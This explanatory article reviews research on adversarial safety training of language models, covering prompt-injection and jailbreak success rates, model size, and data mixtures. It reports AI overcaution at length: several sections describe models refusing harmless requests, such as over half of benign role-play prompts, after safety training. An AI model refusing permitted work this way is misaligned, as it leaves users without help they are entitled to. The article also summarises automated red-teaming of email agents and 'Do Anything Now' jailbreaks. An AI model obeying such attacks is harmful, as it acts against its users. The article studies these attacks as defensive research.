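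OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on a test of harmless biology questions, GPT-5.5 avoided over-refusal 91.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 98.9% of the time. This suggests that GPT-5.6 did not become more cautious in general. But a model that wrongly ignored part of an email could still do well on this test, so the test can't replace measurements on the tasks that GPT-Red attacks.

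### GPT-6 Astra and tests by outsiders

OpenAI continued this approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injections, the ASR per query fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. On direct injections, it fell to 0.01%.

Astra improved less on attacks collected by an outside company. Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for security weaknesses, evaluated Astra on 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions. The company estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, about a third of the 27.0% rate against GPT-5.6 Sol.

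The number of attempts doesn't seem to explain the difference between a factor of 18 and a factor of three. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, Gray Swan's estimates would correspond to success rates of 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, a reduction by a factor of 3.5. Astra may have learned more about resisting GPT-Red's style of attack than about resisting other people's. The scenarios also differed, which could explain some of the gap. Gray Swan's test may even overstate the benefit of training, because OpenAI supplied Astra with safeguards switched on, which may have stopped some attacks.

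Astra was also more robust to jailbreaks than Sol, including jailbreaks from attackers that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. One test used a fixed set of prompts that attackers had written to break earlier GPT models. This puts the earlier models at a disadvantage, so the test may exaggerate Astra's improvement.

In late September OpenAI launched dots, agents based on Astra that run continuously and can handle a user's email. The company tested them with an internal version of GPT-Red. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 emails, of which 166 were attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In another test, GPT-Red repeatedly refined a malicious email based on the dot's responses. It made 2,638 valid attempts across 100 separate chains, and none succeeded.

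These results are compatible with a small but non-zero ASR. If the 2,638 attempts were independent, a true rate of 0.11% per attempt would produce no successes about 5% of the time. Attempts within a chain build on each other, so it may be safer to count the 100 chains instead. By the same calculation, GPT-Red's true success rate could be as high as about 3% per chain.

Human testers found early problems with how dots handled sensitive information and when the agents asked the user for confirmation. OpenAI changed the agents' instructions and reports that this fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. Some known vulnerabilities remained at launch. OpenAI judged them acceptable because the attacks were often hard to reproduce and typically needed a lot of preparation, along with either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

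## How model size changes the return on adversarial data

The power law for WildJailbreak comes from a single model with 7 billion parameters, and it might look different for a larger one. A larger model could be harder to attack even before safety training, or it could need fewer adversarial examples or less computation to reach a given attack success rate (ASR). Howe and colleagues tested these possibilities on classifiers. Their larger models were not reliably more robust before adversarial training, and during it they needed fewer examples but more computation.

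### Robustness before safety training

Howe and colleagues first ran GCG on classifiers fine-tuned only on ordinary texts. On film reviews, the median ASR fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model (7.6 million parameters) to less than 20% for the largest (11.6 billion). On spam detection, the ASR was higher for a model with 6.7 billion parameters than for one with 123.7 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, size seemed to make no difference.

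The effect of size was even less clear in the Qwen2.5 models. Larger models seemed somewhat more robust when classifying film reviews and picking the less harmful conversation, but not when detecting spam. The differences between sizes were also smaller than in Pythia, partly because the range of sizes was narrower. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's huge pretraining dataset, which includes a lot of text written by larger models, also contributed.

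Chance has a large effect on these comparisons. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier account of the project, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several checkpoints of each Pythia model of up to about a billion parameters on the same tasks. The checkpoints came from the last 3% of pretraining, yet among the larger models, those of the same model often differed widely in robustness. They report that this variation can outweigh the effect of doubling model size, and sometimes that of a tenfold increase. Pythia's developers pretrained each size only once, so the rise in ASR on the spam task may reflect a few unlucky models rather than an effect of size.

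Even where increasing model size improves robustness, it takes a lot of compute. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024), a talk by a member of the team, describes a fall in ASR from about 90% to 10% that required a roughly thousandfold increase in size. Pretraining a model a thousand times larger on the same text takes about a thousand times as much compute. On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced ASR nearly as much, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed for pretraining.

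#### An early study with people as attackers

Anthropic had found a similar split between models with and without safety training. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 people to try to get harmful responses from models with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. They collected 38,961 conversations and tested four versions of each model:

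- a plain model with one example of a conversation in its prompt
- a model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation in its prompt
- a model that wrote 16 responses each time, from which a second, scoring model picked the two least harmful
- a model trained by reinforcement learning to earn high marks from the scoring model

The researchers also used a scoring model to find the most harmful response in each conversation. By this measure, the version trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as it got larger, while the other three showed no trend. The attackers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size for any version.

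The disagreement between the two measures matters because reinforcement learning trained some of the models to get high scores from the scoring model. A larger model may have improved at that without improving as much at resisting attacks by people. Ganguli and colleagues also paired each model with a scoring model of the same size, so the scoring model's size changed along with the model's.

However, a larger scoring model alone cannot easily explain the trend, because the version that picked from 16 responses used the same scoring models and was about equally hard to attack at every size. The version trained by reinforcement learning caught up with it only at 52 billion parameters. Perhaps the smaller models could not learn as much from the same safety data, but with only three sizes to compare, this explanation is plausible rather than established.

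### Fewer rounds of training, but more computation

Size makes a clearer difference once adversarial training begins. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer training examples, to reach the same ASR.

The training schedule may explain part of this. The largest model trained for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60, so the larger models faced stronger attacks sooner.

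The 2024 experiments suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Howe and colleagues trained all their Pythia models, from 7 million to 1 billion parameters, on attacks from ten-step searches, then attacked the film-review classifiers with 30-step searches. The ASR on the larger models was 50% after three rounds of training, which had added 600 attacks to the data, and fell below 20% after ten. On the smaller models it was still around 50% after ten rounds and 2,000 attacks.

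#### The cost of using a larger model

For the same texts and the same length of search, the cost of a round is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that one model is ten times larger than another and needs half as many rounds to reach the same ASR. Its adversarial training costs

10 × ½ = 5 times as much.

A model ten times larger would use the same total compute only if it needed a tenth as many rounds of adversarial training. If every tenfold increase in size halved the number of rounds needed, a model a thousand times larger would need an eighth as many rounds and 125 times as much compute.

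The real models followed the same general pattern. Howe and colleagues report that larger models needed more arithmetic operations to reach the same attack success rate. They do not give a formula for how the number of rounds depends on model size.

The schedule of five to 60 rounds was an attempt to spend similar amounts of computation on each model, but the models varied too much in size for that. Matching the computation used in eight rounds on a model with one billion parameters would have taken more than 1,000 rounds on the smallest model and less than one on the largest. By the paper's formulas for computation and search length, the first round on the largest model took about 13 times as much computation as all 60 rounds on the smallest.

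Classifiers of every size eventually reached an ASR below 5%, and the smallest got there with much less compute than one round on the largest. In 2024, after only 30 rounds, the small models had seemed to level off at a higher ASR than the large ones. The researchers warned at the time that small models might need many more rounds for a fair comparison, and the later results suggest they were right.

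The comparison reverses if adversarial training compute is measured as a share of pretraining compute. All Pythia models were trained on the same text, so pretraining compute also rises in proportion to model size, and a round of adversarial training takes roughly the same share of it for every model. A larger model that needs fewer rounds therefore needs a smaller share. This comparison is more useful to a developer who has already chosen a large model for its abilities and wants to know how much more compute protecting it will take.

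Whether a larger model is cheaper to protect also depends on where the attacks come from. Suppose that a small model needs 10,000 attacks and one ten times larger needs 5,000, and that finding and training on each attack costs 1 cent of computation on the small model and 10 cents on the large one. The small model is then cheaper to protect, at $100 compared with $500. If people write the attacks for $5 each and the computing costs stay the same, the larger model is cheaper, at $25,500 compared with $50,100. These prices are invented, but Howe and colleagues make the same general point in their 2024 account, where they write that larger models appear to have a profound advantage when good attacks are scarce.

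### Equal rates of improvement

Howe and colleagues found that models of all sizes within a family improved at similar rates during adversarial training. Where a large model started out more robust, it kept its advantage but did not widen it.

Both findings can be true, because a model that starts with a lower attack success rate (ASR) reaches any given level sooner. The table shows two hypothetical models whose ASR halves each time the number of rounds doubles.

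| Rounds | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% |
| 8 | 10% | 5% |
| 16 | 5% | 2.5% |

The larger model reaches 5% after eight rounds and the smaller one after 16, although they improve at the same proportional rate.

The value of a head start depends on how quickly both models improve. If ASR = c·r^(−a) after r rounds, the number of rounds needed to reach a target T is

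r = (c/T)^(1/a).

A lower starting ASR saves a larger share of the rounds when progress is slower. The table uses a = 1, so a model that starts with half the ASR of another needs half as many rounds. If a were 0.5, both models would progress more slowly, and the one with the lower starting ASR would need a quarter as many rounds as the other.

Work on reasoning models points the same way: Wang and colleagues' 1,000 safety examples removed a similar share of unsafe responses at every size.

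A head start may not fully explain the classifier results, because on some tasks larger models were no more robust than smaller ones before adversarial training. In 2024 the team also described larger models as learning faster. Larger models may gain an advantage in the first few rounds, after which the curves run in parallel. The Qwen2.5 results fit a simpler account, since size made less difference in that family both before and after training.

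Safety training on the same dataset will widen the robustness gap between large and small models if the larger ones learn more from each example, but preserve it if they only start out more robust. Howe and colleagues use the first idea to explain why, among Qwen2.5 models already trained to act as safe assistants, larger ones were consistently more robust to GCG. That explanation is less certain because they also found that large and small models improve at equal rates.

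The Qwen2.5 comparison also used different requests for different models, because the researchers counted only requests that a model refused before the attack. Before the attack, the smallest model refused about 56% of all the requests and the largest about 98%.

### Evidence from chat models

Few published experiments vary both the size of a chat model and the amount of adversarial data. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* includes adversarial training only for classifiers. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) surveys the closest existing work on how alignment changes with size, and cites only one work on attack and adversarial-training compute across model sizes. Such experiments are difficult partly because very small models make poor chatbots. Of the Qwen2.5 chat models that Howe and colleagues tested, only those with at least 3 billion parameters refused more than 90% of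 harmful requests when no attack was used.

Researchers have more often compared already released chat models, and their results conflict. According to *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (2026), the HarmBench team found no link between size and robustness within model families of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. In models distilled from DeepSeek, the ASR of GCG rose from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) reports a correlation of only +0.11 between size and average ASR, which could easily be due to chance. The paper suggests that larger models interpret elaborate attacks better, so these attacks succeed more often.

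Safeguard classifiers do not reliably benefit from size either. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma scored 62.4% on a test of safety classification, and the 9-billion-parameter version scored 54.7%. The benefit of size also depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that increasing Qwen2.5 from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters multiplied the effort needed for an attack by 19.8 with GCG but by only 2.7 with another method.

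These comparisons do not isolate the effect of model size, because a developer may use different data or training methods for each model it releases. They also cannot show how quickly each model would improve with more adversarial data.

#### WildJailbreak with a larger model

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* offers a cleaner comparison between its main 7-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same kind of mixture, including 200,000 safety items. The table shows the results.

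| Test | Prompts | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, plain requests from HarmBench | 159 | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| ASR, "Do Anything Now" prompts | 300 | 14.0% | 10.7% |
| ASR, WildJailbreak jailbreaks | 2,000 | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Refusals, adversarial benign prompts | 250 | 1.6% | 2.4% |

The larger model had a lower ASR on all three attack tests, but the differences are small and could be due to chance. On HarmBench, five attacks succeeded against the smaller model and four against the larger one. On WildJailbreak's own jailbreaks, the counts were about 34 and 30, respectively. On the "Do Anything Now" prompts, ten more attacks succeeded against the smaller model.

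Even if the improvement on WildJailbreak's jailbreaks is real, more data might have achieved it with less training computation. Under the power law for the smaller model, lowering the ASR from 1.7% to 1.5% would take about 37% more safety data, or about 74,000 items. Adding those to a mixture of 500,000 would increase the training computation by about 15%, whereas moving to the larger model nearly doubles it. This is a rough estimate. The larger model is also better at ordinary tasks, which is the usual reason for choosing it.

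The larger model was trained with only one amount of safety data, so the comparison cannot show whether that model needed fewer examples. The main results also lack a 13-billion-parameter model trained without the safety data, which would show whether the larger model was safer to begin with.

#### Four chat models and growing amounts of data

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of size and data together in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 chat models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 chat models with 7 billion and 72 billion, each on increasing amounts of data. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one.

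Each model was trained on harmful requests, mostly written as jailbreaks, that it had previously answered unsafely. In each example, the model's own unsafe answer was the rejected response, and a safe answer from a different model was the preferred one. Each model had between 2,153 and 6,410 examples. The tests used topics and jailbreak styles that were absent from the training data.

Before adversarial training, the larger model in each family was clearly safer on the two harder tests. Training then lowered the attack success rate by 10 to 30 percentage points. Three models made most of their gains within the first 2,000 examples, while the small Qwen model improved at a roughly constant rate as examples were added. The larger Qwen model therefore looks more sample-efficient than the small one, but the small Llama model also improved quickly, so size cannot be the only cause.

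Model family affected safety more than model size did. After 1,000 examples, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters was safer than the Qwen model with 72 billion. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues could not find an explanation in the developers' technical reports, which describe similar amounts of pretraining data and earlier use of DPO in both families. The cause is apparently some difference in how the developers trained the models.

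The effect of size within each family is harder to judge because the large and small models used different training settings. The large models used ten times the learning rate and 64 examples per update instead of 8. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters, so this difference alone could change how many examples a model seems to need. Each model also trained on a different set of prompts.

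The longest main run cost about $3 on a small model and $20 on a large one, a difference that would hardly matter to a developer with a few thousand examples. Over-refusal was a more serious drawback of the larger Llama model. It became the safest of the four models, but after training on nearly 4,000 examples it also refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts in two tests of over-refusal. Refusal rates for the other three stayed fairly stable over the same range. Some of the large Llama model's apparent robustness may therefore come from a greater tendency to refuse anything that looks suspicious.

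## How the balance of benign and adversarial examples changes the result

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained their chat models only on harmful requests, which may help explain why the larger Llama model refused so many harmless ones. A model trained only on requests it should refuse can lower its attack success rate (ASR) by refusing more requests of all kinds, so developers usually add harmless examples. The result depends on which harmless examples they add and how many.

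### Learning the style instead of the content

Suppose developers train the book club's assistant on thousands of requests to play a character who gives away an ending, each paired with a refusal. The model could fit this data equally well by learning to refuse to reveal endings or by learning to refuse to play characters. Refusing to play characters may be easier to learn, because role-play openings resemble each other more than the requests that follow them. A model that learns this rule will also refuse a user who asks it to play a librarian and recommend a book.

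Including harmless prompts written in an adversarial style breaks the association between that style and refusal. If half of the role-play requests in the training data are harmless and come with helpful answers, role-play style no longer predicts refusal, so the model has to use the content of the request to fit the data.

A simplified calculation shows how strongly the data pushes a model to do this. Suppose a model chooses between refusing and answering by style alone, and a share h of the jailbreak-style prompts in its training data are harmful. Its best strategy is to give refusal a probability of h, which leaves an average loss of

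−h·ln h − (1 − h)·ln(1 − h).

If every training prompt in an adversarial style is harmful, a model can reach zero loss using style alone, so training gives it no incentive to use the content. The lowest loss possible from style alone is 0.33 when 90% of these prompts are harmful, 0.50 at 80% and 0.69 at 50%. Even a few harmless look-alikes therefore create some pressure to learn to tell the two apart, and the pressure per example is greatest when harmful and harmless prompts are equal in number. The calculation does not identify the best ratio, because real models can combine style and content.

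### WildJailbreak with parts removed

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* tests the effect of this balance by adding different parts of WildJailbreak to the same 300,000 general examples. The full mixture has 50,000 examples of each of the four types. In the table, MT-Bench is GPT-4's average score out of ten for answers to 80 two-part questions. AlpacaEval is the share of answers that GPT-4 rates above those of an older OpenAI model.

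| Safety data | ASR, jailbreaks | Refusals, adversarial benign prompts | ASR, plain requests | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 59.1% | 5.84 | 75.9% |
| All four types | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 6.29 | 74.6% |
| Harmful only | 0.2% | 54.4% | 5.7% | 6.06 | 73.9% |
| Plain only | 57.5% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 6.21 | 72.4% |
| Plain harmful only | 58.2% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 6.08 | 74.5% |
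| Adversarial only | 2.5% | 2.8% | 20.8% | 6.16 | 72.6% |
| Adversarial harmful only | 1.0% | 54.8% | 32.1% | 6.15 | 73.5% |

Removing the harmless examples from training reduced successful jailbreaks from about 34 in 2,000 to about 4, but it raised refusals of adversarial benign prompts from 4 in 250 to 136. A developer who looked only at the attack success rate would choose the less useful model. The usual test of over-refusal would barely reveal the problem, because it uses plain prompts. On XSTest's harmless questions, the model trained only on harmful examples refused 10.0% and the model trained on the full mixture refused 8.8%.

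The last row is the clearest evidence that a model can learn to refuse prompts because of their style. After training on jailbreaks alone, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts written like jailbreaks but complied with almost a third of the plainly harmful requests. A model that had learned to recognize harmful content should have done better on both kinds of prompt.

The adversarial benign prompts may also have made the model more robust to other types of jailbreak. Adding them to the jailbreaks in the training data reduced the attack success rate on "Do Anything Now" prompts from 44.3% to 16.0%. Perhaps the model learned more about the harmful content itself because the benign prompts resembled jailbreaks, though the larger amount of training data could also explain the improvement.

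#### Were the training sets the same size?

The subsets in this comparison were almost certainly smaller than the full mixture. The paper does not give their sizes, but WildJailbreak has only 132,778 harmful examples and 100,100 plain ones, so neither group could supply 200,000 without repeats. If the researchers left parts out without replacing them, the harmful-only model trained on 100,000 safety examples and the model in the last row trained on 50,000.

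The over-refusal is much more likely to come from the missing benign examples than from the smaller training sets. In the earlier scaling experiment, a model trained on only 2,000 items, drawn equally from all four types, refused just 8.8% of the adversarial benign prompts.

The researchers did hold the total constant in the series with 150,000 general examples. The table shows the results with 60,000 safety items.

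| Safety data | ASR, jailbreaks | ASR, plain requests | Refusals, adversarial benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four types | 2.3% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Adversarial only | 2.8% | 15.7% | 2.4% |
| Plain only | 57.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

The mixture had about 15,000 jailbreaks and the adversarial-only set about 30,000, but the two models resisted jailbreaks about equally well. Replacing half of the adversarial data with plain data therefore barely weakened resistance to jailbreaks, and it prevented most of the failures on plain requests. Even a small number of plain examples helped a lot. The 2,000-item mixture contained only about 500 plain harmful requests, but the model trained on it had an ASR of 6.9% on such requests, less than half the rate after training on 60,000 adversarial items.

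Every set in this series had equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, so the series shows the effect of changing the ratio of plain to adversarial data, but not the ratio of harmful to harmless data.

#### How far the scores can be trusted

The adversarial benign prompts and the jailbreaks in the test both use the same tactics as the training data. The refusal rate may therefore be higher than 1.6% for harmless role-play requests that people write in their own way.

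The safety data did not clearly lower scores for general ability. With the full mixture, AlpacaEval fell by 1.3 points and MT-Bench rose by 0.45. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* calls the rise notable, but it may be mostly due to chance. The plain-only model's MT-Bench score is 6.21 in the main results, but 5.97 in the appendix for what appears to be the same model. In the smaller mixtures of all four types, the MT-Bench score varied between 5.86 and 6.24 with no steady trend. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the full mixture lowered the score from 35.0% to 33.0%, which is also within the range of chance.

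### The same ratio in newer models

The full WildJailbreak mixture has one adversarial benign prompt for every jailbreak. The same ratio worked much less well in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026). The paper sampled 64 responses from each of two Llama 3 chat models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, to each of 5,000 WildJailbreak jailbreaks. It kept the jailbreaks that worked on some attempts but not all, and trained each model on half of them, about 1,200, paired with that model's own safe responses.

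The mixed runs alternated these attacks with an equal number of adversarial benign prompts, paired with the model's own helpful answers. One version used the hardest half of the attacks (those that had worked most often), and another used a random half. The last column below uses the combined score from the WildJailbreak experiments, which weights resisting jailbreaks and answering adversarial benign prompts equally.

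| Model and training | ASR, jailbreaks | Refusals, adversarial benign prompts | Refusals, plain harmless prompts | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, before training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 83% |
| 8 billion, hardest attacks only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 57% |
| 8 billion, hardest attacks mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 73% |
| 8 billion, random attacks mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 81% |
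| 3 billion, before training | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 83% |
| 3 billion, hardest attacks only | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% | 54% |
| 3 billion, hardest attacks mixed | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% | 65% |
| 3 billion, random attacks mixed | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% | 70% |

Adding the look-alikes removed much of the over-refusal but raised ASR by a few points. The model saw the same hard attacks in the same order with and without them, so the attacks cannot explain the difference. However, the mixed runs had twice as many examples in total. In comparison runs on ordinary harmless prompts alone, doubling the number of prompts lowered refusals of adversarial benign prompts by only about two points, so extra training alone does not explain the fall in over-refusal. It may explain some of the rise in ASR, because the same doubling raised the smaller model's ASR from 11.8% to 15.7%.

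No trained model had a higher combined score than the model it started from. A developer who considers a successful attack much worse than a wrong refusal might still prefer the trained models.

The same ratio produced much more over-refusal here than in WildJailbreak, and the reason is unclear. A shortage of look-alikes is unlikely to be the main reason, since WildJailbreak's smallest mixture had only about 500 and still kept refusals to 8.8%. But that mixture also included 150,000 general examples and some plain safety data. WildJailbreak's training started from a base model, whereas the Llama 3 models had already learned to refuse and were somewhat overcautious before the experiment. Gupta and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters and used a different judge for refusals.

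The choice of attacks also made a large difference. With the ratio and total fixed, the 8-billion-parameter model refused 49.0% of adversarial benign prompts after training on the hardest attacks and 30.0% after training on random ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the hardest attacks push a model to refuse anything similar, while a broader sample teaches it to make finer distinctions.

### Separating the share from the number

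Bianchi and colleagues added different numbers of safety examples to 20,000 general instructions, which also changed the safety examples' share of the mixture. Over-refusal grew as they added more. With 2,000 safety examples, or 9% of the mixture, LLaMA 7B gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

This problem did not show up in general benchmarks. When the number of safety examples rose from zero to 2,000, the model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, went from 77.2% to 77.1%, and its AlpacaEval score went from 30.2% to 33.0%. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the safety data had too few examples like the prompts in XSTest.

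The WildJailbreak results suggest that a large share of refusals does not always cause this much over-refusal. If its plain-harmful-only run used 50,000 refusals, they made up 14% of the mixture, a larger share than in the LLaMA experiment. Yet the model refused only 10.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 8.4% without safety data. Training on 15 times as much general data as in the LLaMA experiment may have limited over-refusal, although refusals were also worded and judged differently in the two experiments.

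To test what drives over-refusal, researchers would need to vary both the share of attacks and the total number of examples. Suppose a developer tries training sets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, with 50% or 80% attacks and the rest harmless look-alikes. The last two columns of the grid give invented over-refusal rates under two theories, one in which over-refusal depends on the share of attacks and one in which it depends on the number of look-alikes.

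| Training set | Attacks | Look-alikes | Over-refusal if the share matters | Over-refusal if the number of look-alikes matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 50% attacks | 500 | 500 | 10% | 20% |
| Small, 80% attacks | 800 | 200 | 30% | 30% |
| Large, 50% attacks | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10% | 6% |
| Large, 80% attacks | 8,000 | 2,000 | 30% | 10% |

Over-refusal might depend only on the share of attacks in the training set, or it might depend on the number of look-alikes, the benign examples that resemble attacks. In the two small sets, over-refusal rises with the share of attacks under either theory, so the developer needs the large sets to distinguish them. If only the share matters, a large set with 80% attacks causes as much over-refusal as a small set with the same share. If the number of look-alikes matters, the large set with 80% attacks causes less over-refusal than the small balanced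 set, and the developer can safely use a higher share of attacks once the total is large enough.

WildJailbreak provides some evidence that the number of examples matters. As its safety data grew from 2,000 to 60,000 examples, half of them harmless at every size, refusals of adversarial benign prompts fell from 8.8% to 3.2%. The share of attacks within the safety data stayed the same, so it cannot explain the fall.

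When the total number of examples is fixed, raising the share of attacks also reduces the number of benign look-alikes. Going from 50% to 80% attacks in a set of 1,000 adds 300 attacks and removes 300 look-alikes. To find out which change matters, researchers also need runs that hold the number of attacks constant and vary the look-alikes, as Gupta and colleagues did, with a control for the extra training.

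Some recent experiments control either the ratio of harmless to harmful examples or the total number of examples. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) compares ways of choosing attacks and uses two harmless examples for every harmful one at every budget, so the ratio cannot affect the comparison, but the total still grows with the number of attacks. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) holds the total at 1,000 but varies only the mix of two kinds of harmless data. Neither experiment replaces jailbreaks with adversarial benign prompts while keeping the total fixed, which would be the most direct test of how the balance affects robustness.

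#### No ratio that works for every model

Safety data can make up much more than 5% of a training mixture without causing much over-refusal. It made up 40% of the full WildJailbreak mixture, and over-refusal stayed low because half of that data was harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), which studies how models keep their safety training during later fine-tuning, cites earlier work claiming that up to 5% is enough and that larger shares can cause over-refusal. That figure roughly matches the 1,000 safety examples that Bianchi and colleagues added to 20,000.

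A model trained on equal numbers of attacks and adversarial benign prompts can still refuse many of the benign ones. With random attacks and that ratio, Llama 3 refused 30.0% of adversarial benign prompts at 8 billion parameters and 52.4% at 3 billion. Zheng and colleagues' ReSI adjusts the data when a model becomes too cautious, rather than relying on a fixed ratio. Howe and colleagues let attacks make up to 80% of each round's data, but their models were classifiers, so that figure is little help in predicting how often a chat model would refuse harmless requests.

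### What each kind of non-attack data protects

A single figure for the "benign share" combines harmless prompts that resemble adversarial ones, ordinary task data, and safety data replayed from earlier training, even though each protects a model against a different kind of damage.

Training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones makes a model less likely to refuse harmless requests. These look-alikes seem to work best when they resemble the requests the model would otherwise wrongly refuse. In the runs with only plain data, WildJailbreak's plain look-alikes reduced refusals on XSTest from 10.4% to 6.4%. In the runs with only adversarial data, its adversarial look-alikes reduced refusals of adversarial benign prompts from 54.8% to 2.8%.

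Ordinary task data, such as cooking questions or coding requests, helps a model keep its general abilities but does not reliably prevent over-refusal. The WildJailbreak model that refused 54.8% of adversarial benign prompts had trained on 300,000 ordinary examples along with the jailbreaks. Probably few of the ordinary examples looked like jailbreaks, so the model could answer them and still learn to refuse prompts written in that style.

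Ordinary data can also weaken a model's existing safety training. When Gupta and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 1,200 plain harmless prompts with its own responses, its attack success rate (ASR) on ClearHarm's plainly harmful requests rose from 1.1% to 6.8%, and with twice as many prompts it rose to 8.1%. But similar training lowered the smaller model's ASR on jailbreaks from 20.1% to 11.8%.

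The choice of harmless examples seems to matter. In its experiment with a fixed total of 1,000 examples, *Safety Offset Learning* gradually replaced ordinary examples with others that were also harmless but tended to shift the model's behaviour. A content check flagged none of the replacements as harmful, yet the ASR rose as their share increased. The number of examples and the amount of training stayed the same, so neither can explain the rise.

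Reusing safety data while fine-tuning a model for a new task helps preserve the refusals it has already learned. *Unforgotten Safety* compares several methods for preserving refusals in a safety-trained Llama 2 model. In one test, researchers replaced a growing share of the new task data with harmful examples. DER, a method that reuses safety data, withstood this best. But DER and Lisa, which also reuses safety data, refused more harmless prompts than a method that does not reuse it.

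*DataRx* (2026) found a similar trade-off in three open models fine-tuned on GSM8K with different proportions of safety data. Lower ASRs generally came with more refusals on XSTest. The source of the safety data also mattered. A small number of examples from one dataset, Aegis, cut the ASR sharply, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The paper suggests that the models overfitted to the narrow range of risks in the examples.

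Replaying a very small number of earlier training examples may not protect a model's safety training from a deliberate attempt to remove it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested this by mixing about 30 of each model's earlier fine-tuning examples into a new dataset. When the new data was adversarial, two comparison models still complied with more than 75% of harmful requests. A model that had learned during pretraining to reflect on safety before answering kept a low attack success rate.

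### The cost to reasoning

Safety training without any ordinary data can damage a model's other abilities. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests. They compared two kinds of response. DirectRefusal responses all give the same brief reasoning, "I should not answer this question!", and then refuse. SafeChain responses contain long reasoning that varies with the request.

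The table shows the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 (competition maths), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (500 maths problems), and the share of 1,000 harmful requests it answered harmfully.

| Safety data | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
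| SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Huang and colleagues call this loss of reasoning ability a safety tax. With DirectRefusal, the loss was larger than the gain from the model's earlier training in reasoning. The average accuracy of s1.1-32B fell to 32.5%, below the 40.8% of the ordinary chat model from which it was developed.

The trade-off between reasoning and safety varies in these results. On LIMO32B, another reasoning model built from the same chat model, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy from 49.5% to 41.4%, and the share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. DirectRefusal's results may exaggerate its advantage in safety, because its requests and the test's both come from BeaverTails.

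The source of the responses may explain some of the variation. On a third model, DeepSeek32B, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by only one percentage point. A related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's responses, and Huang and colleagues suggest that training data does less damage when it is similar to a model's own output. The STAR-1 results fit this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the safety data for models that had learned from R1's output, and most of them lost only a little accuracy. Irpan and colleagues found that training Gemini on its own responses largely preserved its general knowledge, while training it on responses from a much weaker model did not.

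*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) seems to overstate the safety tax by defining it as an inevitable loss of general performance. Bianchi and colleagues and *WILDTEAMING at Scale* found no clear loss when they mixed safety examples with a larger amount of ordinary data. Neither tested reasoning models, however, and Huang and colleagues did not test mixtures, so the results do not show how much ordinary data would prevent the loss in a reasoning model.

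*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as any drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training, so the tax can be zero. Its method first teaches a model to reason about safety, then trains it with reinforcement learning on examples selected for moderate difficulty. Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and warn that their findings may not apply to reinforcement learning.

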